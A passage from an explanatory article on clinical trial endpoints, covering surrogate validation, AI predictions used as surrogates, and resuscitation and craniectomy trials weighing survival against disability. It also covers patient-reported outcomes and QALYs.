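| 5 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 23 | 25 |

On the best line in both versions, deaths prevented per 1,000 patients equal twice the improvement in the surrogate, minus 2, so a new drug that improves the surrogate by 7 units should prevent about 12 deaths per 1,000. R² is the share of the variation in the effect on deaths that the line accounts for. To calculate it, researchers add up the squared distances of the points from the line, divide by the sum of their squared distances from the average, and subtract the result from 1. R² is 1 − 12/292, or 0.96, for the close fit and 1 − 108/388,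 or 0.72, for the loose fit.

Even a fairly high R², such as 0.72, is hard to interpret. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that an R² of 1 is impossible in practice and that there is no clear cutoff below 1 for a good enough surrogate. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the outcome, after allowing for the scatter around the regression line.

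In the close-fit version, the 95% prediction interval for a new trial excludes zero once the surrogate improves by about 3.8 units. In the loose-fit version, the drug has to improve it by about 9 units, which only two of the six trials achieved. A company whose drug improved the surrogate by 6 units would have good evidence of fewer deaths in the first case but not in the second. (These figures treat each trial's results as exact. Allowing for error in them would usually raise the threshold.)

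The method needs many trials, preferably with data on individual patients, because each trial supplies only one data point. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) shows that almost any measurement a treatment changes can be rescaled to match that treatment's average effect on the outcome, so one match is very weak evidence.

### Why correlation across patients is not enough

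Doctors more often see a different kind of evidence, that patients with good surrogate values live longer. This can mislead because the severity of a disease can affect both the surrogate and survival. Suppose 500 patients have mild disease and 500 have severe disease. Without treatment, 80% of the mild group have a good reading and 10% die, compared with 20% and 40% of the severe group. Within each group, the risk of death is the same whatever the reading. Yet across both groups, 80 of the 500 patients with a good reading die (16%), compared with 170 of the other 500 (34%).

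Suppose a drug gives another 100 patients a good reading without affecting the disease. There are still 250 deaths. The surrogate was an excellent predictor only because a good reading was a sign of mild disease.

Something similar may happen in breast cancer. Patients often take drugs before surgery, and some have no invasive cancer left when the surgeon operates, which doctors call a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later recurrence, other serious cancer events or death than the other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet the trial-level R² was 0.03 (confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so researchers could infer almost nothing about how much a treatment improved the longer-term outcome from how much it raised the response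 rate.

Defenders of the measure objected that the 0.03 came from only 12 trials, which mixed several types of breast cancer and very different treatments. That is a fair reason to doubt the figure, but the patient-level correlation still doesn't show that a treatment's effect on the substitute measure predicts its effect on the outcome it replaces.

Buyse and colleagues also describe how a good surrogate can look bad. Doctors may give stronger drugs after surgery to patients without a complete response. If those drugs work, they make survival similar in the two groups, even though the early response did matter. The same can happen with any measure that doctors act on during a trial.

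Another measure, disease-free survival, did much better in a related setting. In eight trials of drugs against HER2, a growth signal in some breast cancers, its trial-level R² with overall survival was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), though the analysis left out one trial that did not fit. It took about 6 years for a fifth of the patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using disease-free survival could roughly halve the wait for results.

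A validated substitute can also become less reliable as treatment changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival once looked like an almost perfect substitute for overall survival, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials of older chemotherapy. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. By then, patients had more treatments available after progression, which probably weakened the link between the first drug's effect on the tumour and how long they lived.

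### Surrogates that have worked

Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has been one of the most successful surrogates, though the CD4 count was a doubtful one for HIV drugs. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* lists viral load among the usual regulatory examples, along with blood pressure for stroke and LDL cholesterol for heart attack. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding a third drug, indinavir, to two older ones suppressed the virus much better and lowered the rate of AIDS or death from 11% to 6%.

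HIV viral load comes close to the ideal substitute measure, where treatment affects patients only through what is being measured. The virus causes the disease, and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. Interleukin-2, an immune signal, raised another substitute measure, the CD4 cell count, without acting on the virus in this way. In two trials published in 2009, with about 5,800 patients in total, it did not reduce serious infections or deaths. Even viral load doesn't capture side effects, and some early HIV drugs raised cholesterol and the risk of a heart attack.

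Blood pressure is so well supported as a substitute measure that, as Ellenberg noted, trials of new drugs for high blood pressure need only show that they lower it. But two drugs that lower it by similar amounts can still differ in other ways. In a large US trial, patients on doxazosin and patients on an older drug, a diuretic, had blood pressures within about 3 mmHg of each other, but the doxazosin patients had about twice the rate of heart failure. The organisers stopped the doxazosin part of the trial in 2000. A trial that measured only blood pressure would have been a poor guide to which of the two drugs to take, though a reasonable one to whether doxazosin worked.

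Bone density is the newest success. On 19 December 2025, the FDA qualified hip bone density, measured by X-ray, as a validated surrogate for trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. According to UCSF, researchers collected the evidence from about 15 companies, and it covered 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients.

Bone density could still be a poor guide to fracture risk for drugs with an unusual effect on bone. In a 1990 trial, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about a third but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and women taking it had more fractures elsewhere. The drug probably made their bones denser without making them stronger.

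### The case for using more surrogates

*Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US innovation policy think tank, argues that good surrogates are valuable and that governments do far too little to produce them. Companies file patents long before a drug goes on sale, so each extra year of trials leaves less time to sell it without competition. This discourages them from working on slow diseases and early-stage disease, where patients survive for many years.

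The main evidence is a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA relied on surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

These figures show that companies respond to shorter trials, but companies would respond just as much if the surrogate were worthless. Whether patients gain depends on how good the surrogate is, as the Institute for Progress accepts. Its example of a bad one is amyloid. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 because it cleared amyloid from the brain, although earlier trials had not shown that this reliably slowed cognitive decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the drug later left the market. Two later drugs that clear amyloid did slow decline in trials, by a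 small amount, so it is still unsettled whether amyloid is a bad surrogate. The Institute for Progress also calls progression-free survival in colorectal cancer a highly predictive surrogate, a claim that fits the older trials much better than the newer ones.

Regulators arguably apply strict standards in the wrong place. The FDA's formal programme for qualifying new surrogates requires evidence from many trials, while older surrogates stay in use because the agency has accepted them before. A 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer found that 22 had no published meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only 3 of the remaining 15 had consistently strong links.

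The bone density project took 12 years, even though the trials had already routinely measured bone density. Institute for Progress' *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* says bone density is the only surrogate to have made it through the programme. No single company has much reason to pay for such work when its competitors can use the result for free, so there is a good case for public funding.

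The same research might well lead regulators to drop some surrogates. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites an estimate that trials whose main outcome is a surrogate overstate the benefit by more than 40%. The lower end of the confidence interval was only 5%, so the size of the exaggeration is uncertain.

### AI predictions as surrogates

Researchers have begun to use an AI model's prediction as the surrogate. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, set out when this could work, using heart failure as an example. They train a model on untreated patients to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, then apply it to ECGs taken before and after treatment. If the two ECGs are two years apart, the model predicts seven years ahead from the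 first and five from the second, so that both predictions are for the same date. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated treatment effect.

Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk of heart failure from the first ECG and 15% from the second. The treatment appears to have cut the risk by 5 percentage points. That is correct only if the ECG captures all of the treatment's effect on risk, and if the same ECG means the same risk in treated and untreated patients. Dean and colleagues point out that these conditions can't be tested without data on the true outcomes. A more accurate model doesn't remove the need for that data, because its accuracy was established in untreated patients. A model trained on heart attack survivors, in whom fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, would have predicted a benefit from the drugs in CAST.

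One proposed check compares predictions with a small number of real outcomes. If the patients whom researchers follow to the end have a 17% risk instead of the predicted 15%, the estimated benefit shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. The check saves money, but researchers still have to wait for those outcomes.

The safest use of AI for substitute measures is to automate a measurement that doctors already make. The FDA has accepted an AI tool that reads liver biopsies in trials for a form of fatty liver disease. If the tool reads biopsies as well as a pathologist does, its readings are as good a surrogate as the pathologist's, though biopsy results still have to predict how patients will do.

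### Patients unlike those in the trials

Even when the drug is the same, an improvement in a surrogate may prevent a different number of deaths in new patients. Suppose a given improvement prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 younger patients but only 5 per 1,000 older ones. It would then prevent 17 deaths per 1,000 patients in a trial where 80% are younger, but only 8 per 1,000 in a clinic where 80% are older.

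When a trial's patients are younger than a clinic's, researchers can reweight the trial's results to match the clinic's patients. This works only if the trial included enough older people and the researchers recorded the traits that affect the results. It fails if, say, frailty matters more than age and nobody measured it.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, combine reweighting with a worst-case calculation. Because no patient is both treated and untreated, the same trial data can fit many patterns of individual benefit and harm. Their method scores a surrogate by how well it would predict individual treatment effects under the worst of the patterns they consider plausible. The score shrinks towards zero if the data are compatible with the surrogate improving in patients whom the treatment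 harms. They tried the method on kidney disease trials, using the change in kidney function at 18 months to predict the change at two years. This is a fairly easy test, because both are the same measurement taken six months apart, and it doesn't show whether either one predicts kidney failure or death.

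## Emergency treatments that saved lives and left severe disability

Some treatments lower the death rate but leave it unclear whether patients are better off. The hardest cases to judge come from emergencies that deprive the brain of oxygen or compress it. Many survivors cannot walk or look after themselves, so a treatment that saves more people may also leave more people severely disabled. Counting deaths was enough to reveal the harm in CAST, but it can't show whether these treatments benefit patients overall.

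### Adrenaline in cardiac arrest

When someone's heart stops, paramedics press on the chest, give electric shocks if the rhythm might respond, and often inject adrenaline (epinephrine in the United States). *Improving vasopressor use in cardiac arrest* explains that the drug narrows blood vessels, which pushes more blood into the heart's arteries and makes the heart more likely to restart. The drug may also reduce flow through the smallest vessels of the brain. Doctors used adrenaline for about half a century based mostly on observational evidence. An Australian trial comparing it with a placebo aimed to recruit 5,000 patients but closed after 601.

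In the much larger PARAMEDIC2 trial, which ran from 2014 to 2017, paramedics in England and Wales gave 8,014 patients either adrenaline or salt water, without knowing which. *A Randomized Trial of Epinephrine in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2018) reported that 130 patients on adrenaline (3.2%) and 94 on placebo (2.4%) were alive after 30 days. That is about one extra survivor for every 113 patients given adrenaline, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02).

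The researchers graded survivors on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). They counted a score of 3 (moderate disability) or less as favourable. A score of 4 or 5 means that the patient can't walk or attend to bodily needs without help, or is in a vegetative state. The table converts the results at hospital discharge to rates per 10,000 patients treated.

| Outcome at discharge | Adrenaline | Placebo | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
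|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 314 | 225 | 89 more (18 to 160 more) |
| Favourable outcome | 217 | 185 | 32 more (30 fewer to 93 more) |
| Severe impairment | 97 | 40 | 57 more (21 to 93 more) |

Nearly two-thirds of the extra survivors had severe impairment. The increase in severe impairment is fairly well established, but the increase in favourable outcomes could be zero or nearly three times the estimate.

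Restarting the heart would have been a very misleading endpoint. According to The Hospitalist, the heart restarted in 36.3% of patients given adrenaline and 11.7% of those given placebo. For every 10,000 patients, that is about 2,460 extra restarts, but only 89 more people left hospital alive.

Among survivors, 31.0% of those given adrenaline had severe impairment, against 17.8% of those given placebo. The two groups aren't comparable, because adrenaline probably kept alive some patients whose brains had already gone too long without oxygen. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the drug damaged the brains of people who would otherwise have recovered well. The number of favourable outcomes was slightly higher on adrenaline (87 against 74), so there is no sign of a net loss of good recoveries. The drug might still have harmed some patients' brains while saving other people, and the trial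 can't separate the two effects.

Haywood, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Long term outcomes of participants in the PARAMEDIC2 randomised trial of adrenaline*, followed the survivors for a year. By then 107 patients on adrenaline and 80 on placebo were still alive, so the 89 extra survivors per 10,000 had fallen to about 66. At six months, 78 patients on adrenaline and 58 on placebo had a favourable outcome, or about 50 more per 10,000 (from 10 fewer to 110 more). Of these, 57 on adrenaline and 41 on placebo had slight disability or none. These results don't prove that adrenaline produces more good recoveries, but the estimates all favour it.

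Quality-of-life scores were similar in the two groups, but many survivors did not answer. At three months the researchers had questionnaires from about three-quarters of survivors, and the most disabled were the hardest to follow up. By six months they had 79 questionnaires from the adrenaline group and 49 from the placebo group, and more of the patients missing from the placebo group had been in good condition. On a simpler question, 47% of respondents in the adrenaline group needed another person's help with daily activities at three months, compared with 31% on placebo.

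Estimates of impairment also depended on the test used. The average survivor scored in the normal range on a short memory and reasoning test at three months, but a questionnaire for relatives and others who knew the patient suggested that 58% had significant cognitive impairment.

### Removing part of the skull

An injured brain swells, and because the skull can't expand, the rising pressure can cut off the brain's blood supply. Surgeons can relieve the pressure by removing a large piece of skull, an operation called decompressive craniectomy. Doctors long worried that the operation simply produced more survivors in a vegetative state.

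The RESCUEicp trial tested the operation as a last resort. It enrolled 408 patients aged 10 to 65 whose pressure had stayed above 25 mmHg for at least an hour despite other treatments. The trial assigned half to surgery and half to continued medical care, usually with barbiturates, strong sedatives that reduce the brain's need for blood. At six months, 26.9% of the surgical group had died, compared with 48.9% of the medical group.

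Researchers graded patients on the eight-level Extended Glasgow Outcome Scale. The table shows how many more or fewer patients per 100 were at each level with surgery. The two-year figures come from *Evaluation of Outcomes Among Patients With Traumatic Intracranial Hypertension* (2022), except those for the two grades of good recovery, which come from the Neurocritical Care Society's *Does surgical treatment of refractory traumatic intracranial hypertension improve outcomes?* (2023).

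| Outcome | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | −22.1 | −21.5 | −20.5 |
| Vegetative state | +6.3 | +4.5 | +4.3 |
| Lower severe disability (dependent on others for care) | +7.5 | +4.1 | +2.2 |
| Upper severe disability (independent only at home) | +7.4 | +9.5 | +6.5 |
| Lower moderate disability (independent outside the home) | −0.1 | +2.5 | +4.7 |
| Upper moderate disability (the same, with less disruption) | +3.9 | −0.4 | +2.8 |
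| Lower good recovery (normal activities, some problems) | −0.7 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Upper good recovery (no problems) | −2.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 |

At six months, nearly two-thirds of the 22 extra survivors were in a vegetative state or dependent on others for care. At two years, 6 of the 21 extra survivors were in either condition, and about 8 had only moderate disability. The old worry was partly right, because surgery left more people in a vegetative state, but most of the extra survivors were not in that state.

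Between six months and two years, 30.4% of the surgical group and 14.5% of the medical group improved by at least one grade. This difference may not mean that patients recovered better after surgery, because the percentages include patients who had already died. The medical group had more deaths, so fewer of its members could improve. The two-year analysis covers only 356 of the 408 patients.

Doctors eventually operated on 37% of the medical group, when they judged that these patients were deteriorating. The trial therefore probably underestimates both how many lives surgery saves and how many survivors it leaves with severe disability.

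### Lower pressure without better outcomes

An earlier trial, DECRA, used the operation much sooner. It enrolled 155 adults within 72 hours of a severe injury, once their pressure had exceeded 20 mmHg for 15 minutes in an hour. Surgery succeeded on the measures that intensive care doctors watch from day to day, lowering the pressure and reducing the time patients needed on a ventilator.

But patients who had the surgery did no better than those who had standard care. Cooper, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Outcomes at Twelve Months after Early Decompressive Craniectomy*, reported that 70% of the surgical group had an unfavourable outcome at six months, against 51% with standard care. At 12 months the figures were 59% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Death rates were almost equal, with 15 deaths among 73 surgical patients and 16 among 82 given standard care.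 Eight surgical patients were in a vegetative state, compared with two given standard care, and six had made a good recovery, compared with 17.

Surgery lowered pressure in the skull in both trials but saved lives only in RESCUEicp. Cooper and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing and severity. About half of RESCUEicp's medical group died, so there were many deaths to prevent. In DECRA, fewer than one in five died without early surgery, but patients who had it still faced its risks, which include bleeding, fluid on the brain, and damage to tissue that bulges through the opening.

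DECRA's result applies to a narrow group. *Decompressive craniectomy*, a guide for acute care doctors, notes that the trial enrolled fewer than 5% of the patients it screened, and that some in the surgical group probably didn't need the operation. The numbers of vegetative survivors were also small, and the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

### Where to draw the line

Trials often reduce a disability scale to two categories, favourable and unfavourable. DECRA counted patients as favourable only if they were independent outside the home. RESCUEicp also included people who could manage at home but needed help with shopping or travel. Its organisers agreed on this wider definition before the results were known, because they expected many poor outcomes. The definition had a large effect on the trial's conclusion, as the 12-month figures show.

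| What counts as success at 12 months | Surgery | Medical care | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 69.6% | 48.0% | 21.5 |
| Alive and not in a vegetative state | 63.4% | 46.4% | 17.0 |
| Independent at home, or better | 45.4% | 32.4% | 13.0 |
| Independent outside the home, or better | 32.0% | 28.5% | 3.5 |
| Good recovery | 9.8% | 8.4% | 1.4 |

Surgery was clearly better under RESCUEicp's definition (p = 0.01), but under DECRA's the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues accept RESCUEicp's approach as valid but say it is a matter of opinion whether being independent only at home is a good target for patients and families.

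The result also depends on when patients were assessed. By RESCUEicp's own definition, 42.8% of surgical patients and 34.6% of the others did well at six months, a difference that was not significant. At two years, the figures were 45.1% and 31.0% (Meglio, 2022, *Decompressive Craniectomy Shows Greater Improvements in Traumatic Intracranial Hypertension Than Standard Treatment*). DECRA's result depends less on the definition. By RESCUEicp's definition, 49% of DECRA's surgical patients and 62% of the others did well at 12 months, so surgery still looks no better.

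A two-category endpoint that counts both death and severe disability as failure can't distinguish between them. If a treatment prevents 20 deaths but leaves all 20 survivors dependent on others for care, the result doesn't change. Treating the two outcomes as equal would make sense only if such a life were no better for the patient than death. Reporting every grade of outcome, as RESCUEicp did, leaves that judgement to patients and families.

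### Is severe disability worse than death?

Gavin Perkins, who led PARAMEDIC2, said in a statement quoted by The Hospitalist that the team's work with patients and the public had found that survival without brain damage was "more important to patients than survival alone". The statement includes no figures, but the claim is very likely true.

This preference doesn't show that adrenaline is a bad treatment, because a person can prefer a good recovery to severe disability and still prefer severe disability to death. The drug would clearly go against that person's wishes if it reduced the chance of a good recovery, but there was no sign of this in PARAMEDIC2.

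A rough calculation shows how much depends on the comparison with death. Let a favourable outcome count as 1, death as 0, and severe impairment as some number w. Using the estimates at discharge, the benefit per 10,000 patients is 32 + 57w. This is positive unless w is below about −0.56. Severe impairment would have to be not just worse than death but more than half as bad as a good recovery is good. If adrenaline in fact produces no extra good recoveries, though, any negative value of w makes it harmful on balance. (The calculation ignores how long people live and the effects on their families.)

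Many people say that some disabled states are worse than death. Rubin and colleagues (2016) asked 180 seriously ill hospital patients to compare such states with dying. More than half rated being unable to get out of bed, or being incontinent of both bladder and bowel, as equal to or worse than death.

People who live with severe disability often rate their quality of life higher than outsiders expect. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54% of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The researchers called this the disability paradox. Respondents who rated their lives highly often talked about relationships, purpose and a sense of control, while those who rated them poorly often described pain and fatigue.

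People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only with their eyes. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of a French association for people with the syndrome. Of the 65 whose answers they could analyse, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only 7% wanted euthanasia, but 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, so a person can value their life and still not want resuscitation.

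Adaptation probably explains part of the paradox. People find new activities and adjust their goals. Those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may also judge their lives by lower standards, a change known as response shift. Whether adaptation makes their reports less reliable depends on the account of welfare. For a hedonist, someone who has come to enjoy life again is doing well. An objective list theorist could reply that the person has still lost mobility and independence, however content they feel.

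Selective response is a more serious problem for the locked-in survey. The association invited 168 members, so the 47 happy respondents were 72% of those analysed but 28% of those invited. The true share among members could be as low as 28%, or higher than 72% if those who didn't reply were happier than those who did. The survey also missed people who had died or had never joined the association. Even 28% would show that a good life with the syndrome is possible, though not that it is typical.

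Outsiders also seem to misjudge disability badly. Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked emergency staff in the United States to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92% of a group of people who had such an injury. Selection may have raised the second figure, but only extreme selection could explain the whole gap. Prejudice may explain some of it, and people may also picture the loss and forget how much of ordinary life would continue. Emergency staff should therefore be wary of relying on their own sense of which lives are worth saving.

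These findings apply only partly to the extra survivors in PARAMEDIC2 and RESCUEicp. Spinal cord injury and locked-in syndrome usually leave a person able to think, remember and recognise their family. Lack of oxygen and severe head injury often damage those abilities, and the worst affected can't answer a survey. Someone in a permanent vegetative state may have no conscious experience, and so no way to adapt to disability. The disability paradox is therefore good evidence against treating physical dependence as equivalent to death, but weak evidence about survivors with the most severe brain damage.

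### Current advice on adrenaline

Resuscitation guidelines still recommend adrenaline. The American Heart Association's *Adult Advanced Life Support* (2025) gives it the strongest class of recommendation for adults in cardiac arrest. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult advanced life support guidelines* (2025), based on the European guidelines, tell crews to give 1 mg as soon as possible if the rhythm can't be treated with shocks, and otherwise after the third shock. Crews then repeat the dose every three to five minutes.

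The American Heart Association accepts that studies have not shown that adrenaline increases survival with good brain function. It supports giving the drug because nobody can recover without first surviving, and because crews have no practical way to tell during an arrest which patients will recover well. The first argument is weak by itself, because restarting the heart is also necessary for recovery but was a poor guide to it. The second is much stronger, because if crews withheld adrenaline from everyone to avoid severe impairment, some people who would have recovered well would probably die.

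Giving adrenaline earlier might improve the balance. The American Heart Association cites a later analysis of PARAMEDIC2 in which the drug no longer made a difference after about 20 minutes without a pulse. In the trial, the typical patient received the first dose about 20 minutes after the emergency call, so for many it may have come too late. But the researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, and the benefit of a faster service would have to be tested separately.

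PARAMEDIC2 estimated that early defibrillation saves one in 5 cardiac arrest patients and bystander chest compressions save one in 15, compared with roughly one in 113 for adrenaline.

Once the heart has restarted, doctors have time to assess the damage and may stop treatment if the outlook is very poor, though disputes over that decision sometimes reach the courts. The extra cases of severe impairment in PARAMEDIC2 were counted at discharge, after any such decisions, so stopping treatment later did not prevent them. Resuscitation Council UK recommends that patients and doctors discuss resuscitation in advance and record a plan, which gives people who would rather die than survive with severe brain damage a chance to say so.

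## How patients' own reports became evidence

Emergency staff badly misjudged how people with spinal cord injuries would rate their own lives. Cancer trials long relied on similar judgements by outsiders. In the late 1940s the American oncologist David Karnofsky and colleagues devised a scale to rate how well a patient functions, from 100 (normal, no complaints) through 40 (disabled, needing special care) to 0 (dead). A doctor picks the number, usually in a minute or two.

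Doctors still use the Karnofsky scale, partly because it helps to predict survival. Péus, Newcomb and Hofer (2013), in *Appraisal of the Karnofsky Performance Status*, call it a valuable tool after more than 60 years, though they also discuss what it measures. It mostly reflects what patients can do. In a trial in advanced breast cancer, described in *Patient-reported pain and other quality of life domains as prognostic factors*, patients with higher ratings had less pain and were more active, but the ratings had no significant link with psychological distress. *Clinical Outcome Assessment Tools for Evaluating the Management of Gliomas* cites a study of 200 people with brain tumours in which better quality of life was associated with freedom from depression, an active social life and energy, none of which the scale covers.

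Care teams also miss up to half of patients' symptoms, according to Basch, Charlot and Dueck (2020) in *Population‐level evidence of survival benefits of patient‐reported outcome symptom monitoring software systems*. *Feasibility of implementing a text-based symptom-monitoring program* reports that when doctors and patients disagree about how bad a symptom is, doctors underestimate it more often than they overestimate it. Asking patients directly can help, but a badly written question can produce an answer as unreliable as the doctor's estimate.

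### Building a questionnaire

The QLQ-C30, a 30-question form from the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer, is one of the most widely used questionnaires in cancer trials. Five of the questions cover physical function. One is "Do you have any trouble taking a long walk?", which patients answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much).

Suppose a patient's five answers are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 2.2. Researchers convert the average to a scale on which 100 is the best possible function:

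Score = 100 × (1 − (2.2 − 1)/3) = 60

The main standard for such questionnaires came later, in the FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009). The agency expects developers to start with open-ended interviews of patients who have the disease, and to continue until they learn nothing new. Developers then draft questions and ask patients how they understand them. After a pilot test, they drop questions that most people find irrelevant, that nearly everyone answers the same way, or that duplicate others. The QLQ-C30, which has 30 questions, began with 36.

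The FDA also prefers to ask what patients did, because people may say they can do a task they never attempt. The question about long walks can mislead in this way, since someone who gave them up a year ago could truthfully report no trouble with them.

Researchers next test reliability, meaning whether the questionnaire gives consistent results. Patients whose condition is stable should get similar scores if they answer twice. Answers to questions on the same scale should also agree, which researchers measure with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as the answers agree more closely. In 1993 Aaronson and colleagues reported testing the QLQ-C30 on 305 people with lung cancer in 13 countries. Every scale with several questions reached the usual minimum alpha of 0.70 except the one on work and household tasks, which the developers later reworded.

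Validity, whether the questionnaire measures what it is supposed to, is harder to establish. Nobody else can feel a patient's nausea, so there is usually no correct answer to compare with. Researchers instead predict how scores should vary and check whether they do. Aaronson and colleagues found that patients whom doctors rated as fitter had better scores on most scales, and that several scores moved in the expected direction when the doctors' ratings changed. The questionnaire was meant to improve on those ratings, but the two should still roughly agree on physical function, because doctors can see whether someone is able to walk.

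Finally, researchers need to know how large a difference matters. Osoba and colleagues (1998) asked people with breast or lung cancer whether they had changed since their last questionnaire. Scores had changed by about 5 to 10 points on average for those who said "a little", and by 10 to 20 for those who reported a moderate change. Changing one answer by one step changes the physical function score by 6.7 points, so a "little" change is about the smallest that one patient can record. A large trial can detect an average difference of 2 points, which few patients would notice. For this reason the FDA discourages companies from basing claims on statistical significance alone.

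### What regulators ask for

The FDA applies the same standard of evidence to a claim based on patients' reports as to any other claim on a drug's label. The claim must also match what the questionnaire measured. If a drug relieves pain but none of the other symptoms, the company can claim pain relief but not a general improvement in symptoms. The old epoetin label's claims about "life satisfaction, and happiness" would have had trouble meeting that standard.

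The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), a final guidance issued that October, extends the approach to reports by doctors and other observers and to performance tests such as grip strength. Companies should explain why the patient is the right person to ask, and show that the questions cover the important parts of the problem and that the score reflects something that matters in patients' lives. They should also show that misunderstanding, poor memory and fatigue don't distort the answers too much. A companion guidance on turning scores into trial endpoints and deciding how large an effect is meaningful was still a draft in April 2026, according to *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026).

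The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is at an earlier stage. Its draft *Reflection paper on patient experience data* (2025), which was open for comment until January 2026, encourages companies to consider patients' experience from the start of a drug's development and to use validated methods. It gives no detailed instructions on method and acknowledges that existing European guidelines are fragmented or outdated. Companies can ask the agency for advice on individual studies.

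Neither document requires a company to collect patients' reports. That may partly explain why some of the trials behind approvals for digestive cancers had no quality-of-life data.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Questionnaires like the QLQ-C30 score pain, function and other aspects of health separately, but they don't show whether less pain is worth a shorter life. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines length and quality of life in one measure by multiplying each year of life by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is death.

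A retired teacher with advanced cancer can expect six comfortable months without chemotherapy or ten hard months with it. Suppose each comfortable month has a quality-of-life weight of 0.8 and each hard month has a weight of 0.45.

| | Length of life | Weight | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chemotherapy | 6 months | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Chemotherapy | 10 months | 0.45 | 0.833 × 0.45 = 0.375 |

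By this measure she is slightly better off without chemotherapy. But if the weight for the hard months were 0.5 instead of 0.45, chemotherapy would give 0.417 QALYs and score higher. The calculation also leaves out her grandson's graduation, which is what she cares about most.

The weights usually come from two groups, patients and the general public. Patients describe their health on a short questionnaire such as the EQ-5D-5L, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at five levels. *Palliative Surgery or Metallic Stent Positioning for Advanced Gastric Cancer* explains that the answers form a five-digit code, which researchers convert to a single value using data from the general population. Many of those values come from time trade-off surveys, in which an interviewer asks members of the public how many years in full health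 would be as good as ten years in a given state of health. If the answer is seven, the weight is 0.7. States that people consider worse than death get negative weights.

Patients describe their health, and people who are mostly not in that state of health assign it a value. Health systems can justify this because the public pays for the treatment. The FDA discourages companies from using these values to show that a drug helps patients unless the companies have shown that the values suit the people in the trial.

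Disability advocates object that QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives. If a year with a disability is weighted 0.7, a drug that adds ten years of life is worth 7 QALYs for someone with the disability and 10 for someone in full health. A health system that pays a fixed maximum per QALY would pay less to extend the disabled person's life. In 2010 the US Congress barred Medicare from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage or payment.

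Defenders reply that the low weight can also benefit disabled people. A treatment that removes the disability for ten years is worth 3 QALYs, but it would be worth none if life with the disability had a weight of 1. Health agencies also generally use QALYs to compare treatments, not to choose between individual patients.

The reply defends the weights well, but it doesn't answer the objection about saving lives. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.9, as the disability paradox might justify, would increase the value of ten added years from 7 to 9 and reduce the value of the cure from 3 to 1. Any weight that gives credit for the cure must discount the added years. One alternative is to value added years equally for everyone and use weights only for changes in quality during the years a patient would have lived anyway. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US group that assesses drug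 prices, reports a measure of this kind alongside QALYs. The measure's drawback is that a drug gets no extra credit for improving the quality of the added years.

### A trial in which asking about symptoms lengthened life

Doctors can also use patients' reports to guide care. The oncologist Ethan Basch tested this with 766 people starting chemotherapy for advanced cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. One group reported 12 common symptoms online, both at visits and between them. If a symptom was severe or getting worse, a nurse received an email alert. Nurses responded to about three-quarters of these alerts, for example with advice, medication or a change in chemotherapy. The other group received usual care. They discussed symptoms at visits and could phone between them.

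The main endpoint was quality of life at six months. *Remote Oncology Care* reports that it improved in 34% of patients in the monitoring group and 18% of those with usual care. The paper also reports that 34% of monitored patients went to an emergency department, compared with 41% of those with usual care. Over the first year, patients had an average of 8.7 quality-adjusted months with monitoring and 8.0 without it.

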